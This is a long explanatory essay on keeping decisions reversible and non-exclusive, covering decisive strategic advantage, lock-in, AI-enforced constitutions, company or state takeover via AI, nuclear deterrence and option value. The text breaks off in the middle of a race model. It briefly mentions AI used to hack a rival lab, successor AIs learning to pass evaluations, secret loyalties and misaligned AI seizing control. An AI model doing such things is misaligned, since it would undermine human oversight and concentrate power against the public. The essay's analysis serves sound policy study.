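# Keeping Decisions Reversible and Non-Exclusive to Prevent Winner-Take-All Outcomes

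## What is a winner-take-all decision, and what does it mean to rule one out?

A winner-take-all decision is one that would give a single person, company or country a decisive and permanent advantage over everyone else. Some philosophers and policy researchers want to rule such decisions out through norms, institutions or technical constraints, so that people can still undo important choices and no single actor makes them alone. Most of these writers focus on advanced AI because it might let one actor quickly pull far ahead of the rest. They draw on older ideas from economics, international relations and constitutional thought.

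Space settlement is a clear example. Suppose a country launches small self-replicating spacecraft, often called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, toward other star systems. Each craft builds factories from local material and holds its system for the country that sent it. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses a version of this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He estimates that sending craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to all the galaxies outside it, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. But one minute of that output equals tens of millions of years of humanity's present energy use, so a country would need a vast industry in space before it could try this. Reaching a few nearby stars would take far less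 energy.

The only country that might be able to reverse the launch is the one that gains from it. The craft in MacAskill's example build a radio telescope array to receive further instructions, so the launching country might still be able to change its mind. No rival could catch craft already travelling at nearly the speed of light. Once the craft arrived, a rival would have to take the star systems by force, and MacAskill thinks it plausible that star systems are much easier to hold than to conquer. The other countries had no say in the launch and, if star systems go to whoever arrives first, could never make the same gain later.

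### Decisive advantage and how AI might produce one

The launching country would be on its way to what researchers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others and to keep that position indefinitely. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", which leaves open how long the domination lasts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, uses a newer definition that includes duration. The actor must be able to get what it wants "across all levers of power" and to keep doing so indefinitely.

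How long an advantage lasts matters a great deal. In the early Cold War only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers argued for a preventive war while the lead lasted. The lead was enormous, but the Soviet Union was already closing it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog essay that discusses this episode, adds that an advantage is decisive only if its holder could plausibly bring itself to use it. By that test, a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. The test seems sensible for forecasting what actors will do, but it is a worse guide to what people should rule out, because leaders who would never use a capability still pass it on to their successors.

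It is unclear whether anyone could get such an advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. As Patell and Guest say, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

AI matters here because it might open a lead faster than rivals could close it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, with better systems doing better research that produces still better systems. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. If two countries are three months apart and AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. The size of the lead therefore depends on how the gap in time between rivals compares with the doubling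 time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that if progress to superintelligence takes months or years, several projects may advance together, with none far ahead.

### Singletons and lock-in

If one actor fully used such a lead, the result would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and that people found it in their interest to obey. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Countries could also form a singleton by agreement, and it would then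 be odd to call any of them the winner.

Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could stop arms races, or a race to claim space that used up the resources everyone wanted. But a bad one, unlike a bad ordinary state, would have no other states to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show what reform could look like. With good enough surveillance, Bostrom added, it might also last forever.

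That permanence is surprisingly hard to define. The weaker notion is path-dependence: an outcome is path-dependent if it could easily have failed to happen had history gone another way. The stronger notion is lock-in, and the best definition MacAskill knows of is the one that Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They call a feature of the world locked in at a particular time if two things hold:

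- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

Suppose ten forms of world government each have a one-in-ten chance of prevailing on Monday, and by Friday two of them share nearly all the probability. Some lock-in occurred during the week, even though neither government exists yet.

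An outcome can meet this definition without having a winner. Human extinction meets it, and so does a future in which many independent groups send colonists off in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The definition also does not distinguish rash choices from careful ones, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. A society that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind may be as locked in as one that acted on its first guess.

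MacAskill, in the Forethought essay on path-dependence, accepts the definition but finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state with no exit. In many of the cases people worry about, those in power could change course but choose not to. A dictator, for example, could loosen the regime at any time but never does. Under an alternative definition, which *What is lock in* takes from Stafforini and Vandermerwe, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition depends on what counts as persisting. A strict reading excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, and a loose one includes things nobody would call lock-in. The definition also misses turning points. MacAskill argues that whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence could matter for the whole of the future, even if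 the winner's system of government later changes dramatically.

The definition from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman handles these cases, but it depends on the words "notable" and "significantly", and no one can say exactly when they begin to apply. MacAskill concludes that lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. This makes lock-in as such hard to prohibit, since a prohibition needs a line somewhere. It seems easier to ask whether people could undo a particular decision and who gets a share in it.

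### Reversible and non-exclusive decisions

A decision is reversible if people can later undo it without a greater burden than they could bear. It is non-exclusive if others can still take part, refuse or obtain the same benefit.

In everyday life, decisions are often exclusive or irreversible without being both. A town that rents its only market hall to one trader for a year shuts out all the other traders, but the decision is reversible because the town can rent to someone else next year. Publishing a secret recipe is irreversible, but it excludes nobody, since anyone can now cook the dish. A winner-take-all decision is both irreversible and exclusive, as when a farmer buys permanent rights to all the water in a valley.

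Reversibility and non-exclusivity both come in degrees. The farmer's neighbours could in principle buy the water back, but the sale is hardly reversible if the price is more than their farms are worth. Some parts of non-exclusivity also matter more than others. The freedom to refuse a place in a rival's space programme is worth very little to a country that can neither stop the programme nor copy it.

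A winner-take-all decision is both irreversible and exclusive, and securing only reversibility or only non-exclusivity still leaves risks. An irreversible decision that everyone shares in has no single winner, but everyone may come to regret it. If a decision gives one actor control for a limited time, others can take control back when the time is up, unless the holder has used that time to arrange a longer term. MacAskill calls the runaway version of this "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses ten secure years to obtain twenty, and those twenty to obtain forty. Formal reversibility is therefore weak protection when the actor that benefits from a decision also holds the power to reverse it.

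### Norms, institutions and technical constraints

Ruling out a winner-take-all decision means putting up barriers before anyone is in a position to make it. A barrier can be a norm that makes the decision shameful, an institution that requires other people's consent, or a technical constraint that makes the decision physically hard to carry out.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests widespread norms against grabbing resources beyond Earth, rules requiring multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses them, and bans on owning certain types or quantities. A technical constraint on grabbing these resources might be a launch system that won't work until several countries have each entered a key.

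Shame works on people who will still need the good opinion of others afterwards, and a decisive advantage removes much of that need. Patell and Guest run into this problem with public promises. A promise is believable only if breaking it would bring a greater loss than even an aggressive government would expect to gain, and here the expected gain could be enormous. A consent requirement binds only while those who refuse can enforce their refusal. A technical constraint needs no goodwill at the moment of decision, but somebody has to build it, others have to be able to check it, and an actor with enough time and skill may find a way around it.

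Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals, which convey a country's intentions or change its incentives, from what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps after which domination would be extremely difficult or impossible. Only a foreclosure guarantee takes the option "off the table". Most actual proposals fall short of that, and many combine methods. For example, one measure on Patell and Guest's list is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer says how its AI should behave and which it trains the AI to follow. As written, this is a norm. It works more like a technical constraint if training succeeds and the AI refuses to help with an act of domination, and it is also partly an institution if several parties must agree before the developer can change the document.

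### From the singleton to viatopia

Twenty years ago the discussion started from nearly the opposite position. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One benefit Bostrom listed was protection against a bad winner, since a better singleton created early enough could stop a single state or elite from using a technological breakthrough to harm everyone else or take most of the resources.

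By 2018 MacAskill was arguing for a "long reflection", in which humanity first reduces the risk of extinction to almost zero and then spends perhaps ten thousand years working out what is of value before it moves to the stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which he describes the idea. He reasons that Aristotle was brilliant and morally committed and still defended slavery, so people today have probably made equally serious mistakes and should avoid building them into anything their descendants cannot correct. He also said that telling very capable, obedient AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", because it would close off the options that the reflection is meant to protect.

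In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made the idea part of a larger plan. He proposed that humanity first reach a place of safety, where existential risk "is low and stays low", then hold the long reflection, and only after that set about achieving its potential (quoted in *What is existential security*). *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson's attack on the whole proposal, cites proposed lengths for the reflection ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years.

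A plan that starts once the world is safe gives little guidance on how to reach safety while keeping options open. The section "Keeping our options open" in MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought is much more concrete. It recommends preventing autocracy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person), delaying decisions about who owns space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion. MacAskill presents these as unvetted ideas and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

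MacAskill calls the condition worth aiming at viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway stage from which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody can yet say what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. He wants something between a utopian approach, which picks the end state in advance, and a "protopian" one, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for solving the most urgent problem and then the next with no destination in view. He treats the long reflection as one form viatopia could take. An earlier description, quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, lists very low existential risk, room for many moral points of view, many futures still open, and thoughtful processes for major decisions. The 2026 list adds enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so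 even viatopia needs some lock-in.

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill proposed that a short pause in AI development could give decision-makers time to agree on a longer one. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter also wanted mechanisms to block the decisions most likely to be irreversible, such as launching von Neumann probes. Ideally, the commenter wrote, people would "carve as many winner-take-all scenarios out of the action space" (the set of things an actor can do) as they could.

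The comment is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify which scenarios qualify or who would carve them out. It does suggest starting with mechanisms that a single actor might be able to build alone, since their existence could then put pressure on everyone else. The commenter's example is a verified safeguard against secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that someone deliberately puts into an AI to advance a particular actor's interests. Once one company has installed the safeguard, a competitor that refuses to do so starts to look suspicious. A technical constraint could create a norm in this way, at least among actors whose refusal others can see.

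## Which decisions could give one actor permanent control, and how plausible is that?

To gain permanent control, an actor has to get far ahead of everyone else and stay there. Past conquerors sometimes dominated a large region, but never permanently, because rulers died, armies changed sides, and rivals eventually caught up. Advanced AI might turn a small lead into a huge one, and then help keep it by doing the work of soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse.

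### How a small lead could compound

Suppose a single number, x, measures an actor's AI capability, and two actors start at 1 and 0.9. If capability grows in proportion to itself (dx/dt = x), both actors grow exponentially and the leader stays about 11% ahead forever. Growth in an intelligence explosion might be faster than exponential. A simple way to model this is to make growth depend on the square of capability:

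dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = 1 / (1/x₀ − t)

Here x₀ is the starting value and t is time in arbitrary units. Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before it.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

The follower reaches every level about 0.11 time units after the leader does, but the leader can do far more in that time at the end than at the start. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the same point in *Could a company overpower nations?* about the leading AI companies, which are only a few months apart today.

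The formula makes the leader's capability infinite at t = 1, which is impossible, so something has to interrupt the growth before then. Developers might run short of chips or electricity. Some experiments might take a fixed time however clever the researcher is. New ideas might also become harder to find, and if this effect is strong enough, the lead shrinks. With dx/dt = √x, for example, an 11% lead falls to under 2% after ten units of time.

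A ceiling, by contrast, could make even an enormous compounding lead temporary. If both actors follow the x² curve until they reach a limit of 100, the leader gets there first and the follower draws level about 0.11 units later. The winner-take-all decision is the one the leader makes before the follower catches up, such as disarming a rival or claiming resources that nobody could later take back.

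Rivals can shorten the window by copying the leader. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026) that security researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to hack into OpenAI and access many of its algorithmic secrets. Suppose the follower in the table stole enough secrets at t = 0.9 to jump from 4.7 to 9. The leader would again be only 11% ahead, and at t = 0.99 it would be about twice as capable as the follower instead of twelve times as capable.

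It is unclear which curve real AI research follows. Anthropic said in September 2026, as Hashim and colleagues also reported, that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. This shows that the feedback loop has begun, but it is weak evidence for a curve like x². If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. Humans would have to do a much smaller share of the work before the loop could run at machine speed.

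### An AI that enforces a constitution

Even a leader that made good use of its temporary advantage would face the forces that brought down earlier regimes. But in the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill thinks that much of what drove change in the past could stop. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. On his view, new inventions will no longer upset the existing order once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, and a single dominant power would have no outsiders to disrupt it.

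That leaves disloyalty from within. MacAskill summarises a mechanism from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that could deal with it. Suppose one country dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might govern directly. Or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, defer to the AGI when the text is unclear, and watch for anyone building robots that don't obey.
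3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places so that no one disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the enforcing AIs learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. This system would avoid two problems of an ordinary state, where the meaning of a text drifts as new people interpret it and the army may refuse to fire.

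Another problem is that developers would need to give the AGI exactly the goal they intended, because the copies would preserve even a slight mistake. The original might also be bad at evaluating later systems far more capable than itself, since a sufficiently clever successor could learn to pass the test.

The dangerous decision is the second step, giving the AGI control of the army. Until then, an AGI that stores the full constitution and has copies on every continent can only give legal advice, and people can change their minds without much difficulty. Afterwards, anyone who wanted to reverse the decision would have to defeat the system that enforces it.

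A country could set up the same system at home without first dominating the world, and the result might last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power or later came to dominate. Two countries could also have AIs enforce a treaty between them. MacAskill thinks this could benefit both by sparing them the losses of war, provided each could verify what the other's AIs were aligned to.

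### Rulers who do not age and populations designed to agree

So far, dictators who were never removed from power have lost it when they died. Forethought's essay describes a hypothetical in which Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate his personality closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. Biological rulers might achieve something similar if AI-driven medical research found ways to stop ageing.

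Anti-aging treatment would mostly extend power that someone already holds, rather than give anyone control. An ageless ruler can still lose a war or an election, and if everyone has access to the treatment, the ruler's opponents stop aging too. But the treatment would also give rulers a purely selfish reason to hold on to power for centuries. A dictator who expects to die in twenty years needs some ideological motive to care about the state of the world in two hundred.

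New generations are another source of change, because children do not simply inherit their parents' values. After AGI, most new beings will probably be AIs with preferences chosen by their makers, and people might eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. MacAskill expects that citizens of a dictatorship with this ability would support their leader because someone had designed them to, whereas much of the population in *The Handmaid's Tale* secretly dislikes the regime. A leader who was certain of this support would not need secret police.

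Even without a dictator, a society could freeze its values by designing its successors to share them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, such a society would lose one of its main ways of finding out that it was wrong. People might even freeze their own values if they had precise tools for editing their beliefs. A zealot could choose unshakeable faith, and social pressure might push others to make their community's prevailing morality permanent in themselves.

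This decision is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. The technology that installed the preferences could also remove them, perhaps quite easily, but nobody would want to use it for that.

### The arithmetic of lock-in escape velocity

None of these mechanisms has to work perfectly at first. A regime needs only enough security now to build more security later, according to MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity. Whether its rule becomes permanent depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls.

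Consider a regime with a 10% chance of losing power in every period. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty, and it is certain to fall eventually. Now suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The chance of never losing power is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

A regime of this kind is most likely to fall early. If its risk of collapse is 50% in the first period and halves in each period after that, its chance of lasting forever is about 29%. So the best time to stop it is near the start, when it may still look too weak to do harm.

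Permanence in the model also depends on the risk continuing to decline towards zero. If the risk levels off, even at 0.1% per period, the regime is again certain to fall eventually, although it will probably last for hundreds of periods first. The same is true of MacAskill's illustration, in which terms last ten, twenty, forty years and so on. If every term carried a 10% risk regardless of its length, the regime would eventually fall. But it would have a 35% chance of completing ten terms, or more than ten thousand years of rule, which is close enough to permanent for most purposes.

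Real regimes don't follow such regular schedules, because a purge can make a ruler safer this year but create new enemies by the next. The halving case still shows that a ruler's control could become irreversible before any of the permanent mechanisms exist. A government that was secure for only a decade might use that time to build AI-run enforcement. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have done something like this. The values they wrote into the Constitution have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, they could last far longer.

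He expects people to seek permanent control, because they always have. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. People with better motives can be tempted too. A democrat in control of a dominant state might ask whether it was responsible to risk fascists taking over later.

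### How likely is it?

The most specific recent estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

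Without those conditions the number is lower. Someone who thought superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that alignment had a 50% chance of being solved if it did, would get about 9% from these routes (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). The future could still go badly in many of the remaining cases. Misaligned AI might take control, or, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), people might slowly lose their influence without anyone seizing it.

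Most of the 23% involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes in which the leaders of AI companies take control add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it.

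The exact figures deserve little weight. Their ranges are wide, and nonplus acknowledges that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting one large guess into many small ones can expose an inconsistency or a forgotten route, but it can't supply evidence about events that have never happened. The ranking of the routes seems more useful than the total, because people can argue about each step in a route.

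Other guesses are much higher. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a LessWrong forum post, puts the probability that the present course leads by default to stable autocracy above 50%. This estimate relies on the author's own simulation, in which the time for intervention runs out around 2027. The author expects parts of the argument to be wrong. Stable autocracy is also a broader outcome than control by fewer than 25 people, since many separate autocracies could coexist.

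Winner-take-all outcomes also include some that the 23% leaves out, such as a democracy of 300 million people permanently dominating everyone else. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or a coalition of allies far more powerful than all the rest, even if no small group takes over.

Today's distribution of power is a long way from that. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would need about fourteen years to reach 90% of the total. A company that began at 1% would need about twice as long at the same rates. Rivals and regulators would have plenty of time to notice, so a company that wanted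 to overtake states would need a faster route than economic growth.

### Could a company overpower its government?

Cotra describes a possible faster route. As AI grows more capable, people will need AI to protect themselves from it, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and patch weaknesses that other AI systems can discover, and armies may eventually need AI to defend against each other's AI. This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell systems of similar quality. But if one company has a lead of a few months when AI begins to match human researchers, and that lead then grows much larger, no other system may be good enough to defend against its AI. If that company were Anthropic, we might have to rely "entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

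The company could use this position in two ways. If it sold its AI to the government, the police and the armed forces would depend on a system that might be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Cotra likens this to a government run by foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and have a huge superintelligent workforce develop advanced weapons that might eventually threaten even the US military. How plausible this is depends on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research.

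Cotra gives no probability, so this argument doesn't directly contradict the 8%. Cotra and Nonplus differ mainly over the government's ability to act. Nonplus relies on officials noticing the danger while they can still stop it. In Cotra's scenario, they may notice too late, or find that the systems they would use to investigate and respond came from the company. A government can seize data centres and arrest executives as long as it commands stronger forces, so the company's chances depend on keeping the state passive during the few months in which it loses that advantage. The commenter Linch thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, with the executive branch controlling how their models behave. That would stop the company but strengthen the head of government, who accounts for most of the 23%.

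Cotra sees two problems with the remedy of keeping several companies level with one another. A tighter race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe, and nobody knows how to engineer a precise tie. Cotra is more interested in two rules. The first would require a company to sell outsiders any model it uses internally, which would make the benefit less exclusive. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. A third party would have to check compliance with both.

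### Would nuclear weapons prevent it?

The skeptics' main argument against a decisive strategic advantage is that an actor who controlled one country would still face several others with nuclear weapons. As Goldstein and Salib explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), each superpower in the Cold War could expect the other to answer an attack with a second strike that would destroy it. A country that led the world in every other technology would still have to remove the threat of retaliation before it could dictate terms.

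*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic into a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it. Let D be the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, I the cost of striking in any case, and V the value of winning. An attacker breaks even when

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D = 1,000 and I = 1, the prize would have to be worth about 9,000 to justify a strike with a 10% chance of success (π = 0.1). It would have to be worth about 1,000 at 50%, and only 11 at 99%. The dispute about AI and deterrence is largely about how close to 1 AI could push π.

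It is extremely hard for an attacker to be nearly certain of destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons. Suppose the country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one before it fires. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten. To have a 99% chance of sinking them all, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. It would also have to deal with silos and mobile launchers at nearly the same moment, and it could never rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Even a small chance that one weapon would survive and reach the attacker might deter the attempt, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

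Patell and Guest refer to three works on the demanding technical conditions that such an attack would have to meet. One is a manuscript, unpublished when they cited it, in which Coates concludes that a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely even for a country that alone possesses powerful AI. The other two, both from 2025, are by Mitre and colleagues and by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that AI probably won't end deterrence. They agree with their opponents that if AI did end deterrence, it could make one state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries."

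Skeptics also doubt that the lead would be large enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that military advantage is always relative. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that led its development would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. The current race is also close. In November, Zvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #195*, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and trailed it by three points on another. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* suggests that countries may also be able to restore the balance with the same technologies that threaten it, although how they would do so is not yet clear.

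### The replies to the skeptics

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible. Military planners have long considered attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, and a successful one could begin and end a great-power war within hours. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could make such an attack easier. AI-based intelligence might reveal the positions of warheads, missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons might destroy command systems before anyone could order retaliation.

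As this reply shows, the submarine example wrongly treats the chances of finding each of the ten submarines as independent. If AI could track one submarine using data from networks of underwater drones, it might be able to track all ten. The chance of success would then be much nearer to 95% than to 60%. But 95% still leaves a one-in-twenty risk that a rival's missiles destroy the attacker's cities, and a flaw in the tracking method could let all ten submarines survive.

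Missile defence might reduce the remaining risk by stopping the surviving weapons. A November 2026 podcast episode, summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, considers whether control of space could break nuclear deterrence in this way. SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, would include interceptors in orbit. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. The episode also covers countermeasures such as jamming, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Rivals would probably have some warning, because interceptors in orbit take time to deploy and everyone can see the launches.

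Cotra's argument and the table above suggest that close competition may not last. Two companies with nearly equal scores today can still be far apart later if growth becomes steep enough. Scores for released models also give little information about what each company is using internally. Slow diffusion is also a guess about the future, based on how earlier technologies spread when people had to learn to use them. AI that can do the learning and building itself might spread much faster, though it would still need factories and raw materials.

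*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the strongest assumption in the other direction, that the first country to build an AGI aligned with it would dominate its rival in every domain, with no possibility of a second strike. On that assumption, waiting doesn't make a country safer, so deterrence fails. This usefully describes what would follow from total dominance, but it isn't evidence that total dominance is achievable.

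Another reply is that one country could gain control even if nuclear deterrence holds. The threat of retaliation helps protect a country from attack, but it does much less to stop a rival from growing a hundred times richer or being the first to claim most of the resources in space. A country could threaten nuclear war to prevent this, but the threat might not be believable at any particular step, since no single factory or launch would be worth a war. Patell and Guest also mention carefully designed influence operations, which might let the leader get its way without fighting. A small group could also start inside one country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize power in the leading AI country first.

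The skeptics therefore seem to have a stronger case against sudden military conquest than against a rival that slowly outgrows everyone else. An attacker must solve several very hard problems at once and get them right the first time. A rival can outgrow the others as long as they never find a moment when resisting is worthwhile, although this takes longer and gives them more chances to catch up, copy or bargain.

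Fear of a decisive advantage can cause harm even if nobody can obtain one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn, in the interview with Rodriguez, that AI could spur arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and leave leaders with dangerously little time to respond. *Against racing to AGI* describes how this might happen. If a nuclear power believes that others may soon be able to find and destroy its weapons, it has to take ambiguous warnings more seriously and keep its forces closer to launch. It might do this even if its rival has not made the breakthrough it fears.

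## What is gained and lost by keeping options open?

Even a modest chance that one actor could gain permanent control might justify ruling some decisions out in advance. But a rule against irreversible decisions also blocks, or at least delays, good ones. Economists worked out how to weigh these effects in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land.

### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered what to do when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how valuable the land is in its natural state. People will learn more over time, but they can only use what they learn if the land is still undeveloped. An analyst who just compares the average benefits of developing and preserving will therefore undervalue preservation. Claude Henry published the same result in the same year.

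Option value is the extra worth of a choice that lets one decide later with better information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it as the difference between two averages. If K is the later benefit of keeping the land, D is the later benefit of developing it, and E means "the average over everything that might turn out to be true", then

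option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

The gain from keeping options open is what people get on average if they learn the facts before choosing, minus what they get on average if they choose now the option that looks better on average. This gain is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them, and it doesn't depend on people disliking risk. But it is zero if nothing new comes to light, or if people can no longer act on what they learn.

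Suppose humanity must choose between two permanent systems for dividing up space. The right one is worth 100, and the other is worth nothing. The system that looks better today has a 60% chance of being right, so adopting it now is worth 60 on average. Waiting loses 10 but raises the chance of choosing correctly to 90%, so it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. The option value is 30, or 20 after subtracting the loss from delay.

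This result depends on how much people learn. If the wait raised their accuracy from 60% to less than 70%, they would do better to act now. It also depends on surviving the wait. If d is the chance of a disaster that leaves nothing, waiting is better only when

(1 − d) × 90 − 10 > 60, which means d < 22%

An annual risk of 1% adds up to a total risk of 22% in about 25 years, and an annual risk of 0.1% reaches the same total in about 250 years. So nobody should plan to deliberate for thousands of years without first making the world extremely safe.

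For waiting to be worthwhile, there also has to be a better option if the news is bad. If the second system didn't exist, and the first were either worth 100 or worthless but harmless, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 90 − 10 = 44. Winner-take-all decisions usually have alternatives, and mistakes about them could be very harmful.

Irreversible decisions can still be right. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people then weigh against the costs as usual. There is little evidence on how large the reduction is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning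 up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing a year early, before learning more, was over 75% of what they would pay on average. These cases show that option value can be large or small, though neither is much like the division of the galaxy.

Sometimes people can only learn by acting. An oil company finds out whether there is oil under the sea by drilling, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agree that this strengthens the case for some development. They think such cases are less common, since biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling the forest. Even when learning requires action, a small trial may be enough. A ten-year licence to mine one asteroid would teach people a lot about governing space, and they could still change the rules afterwards.

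The theory is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. For choices that people can make by degrees, some economists have found cases in which expecting to learn more is a reason to commit more now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such cases are rare.

### Why a smaller prize can calm a race

A country with rivals also has to worry about what they will do while it waits. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

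- Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
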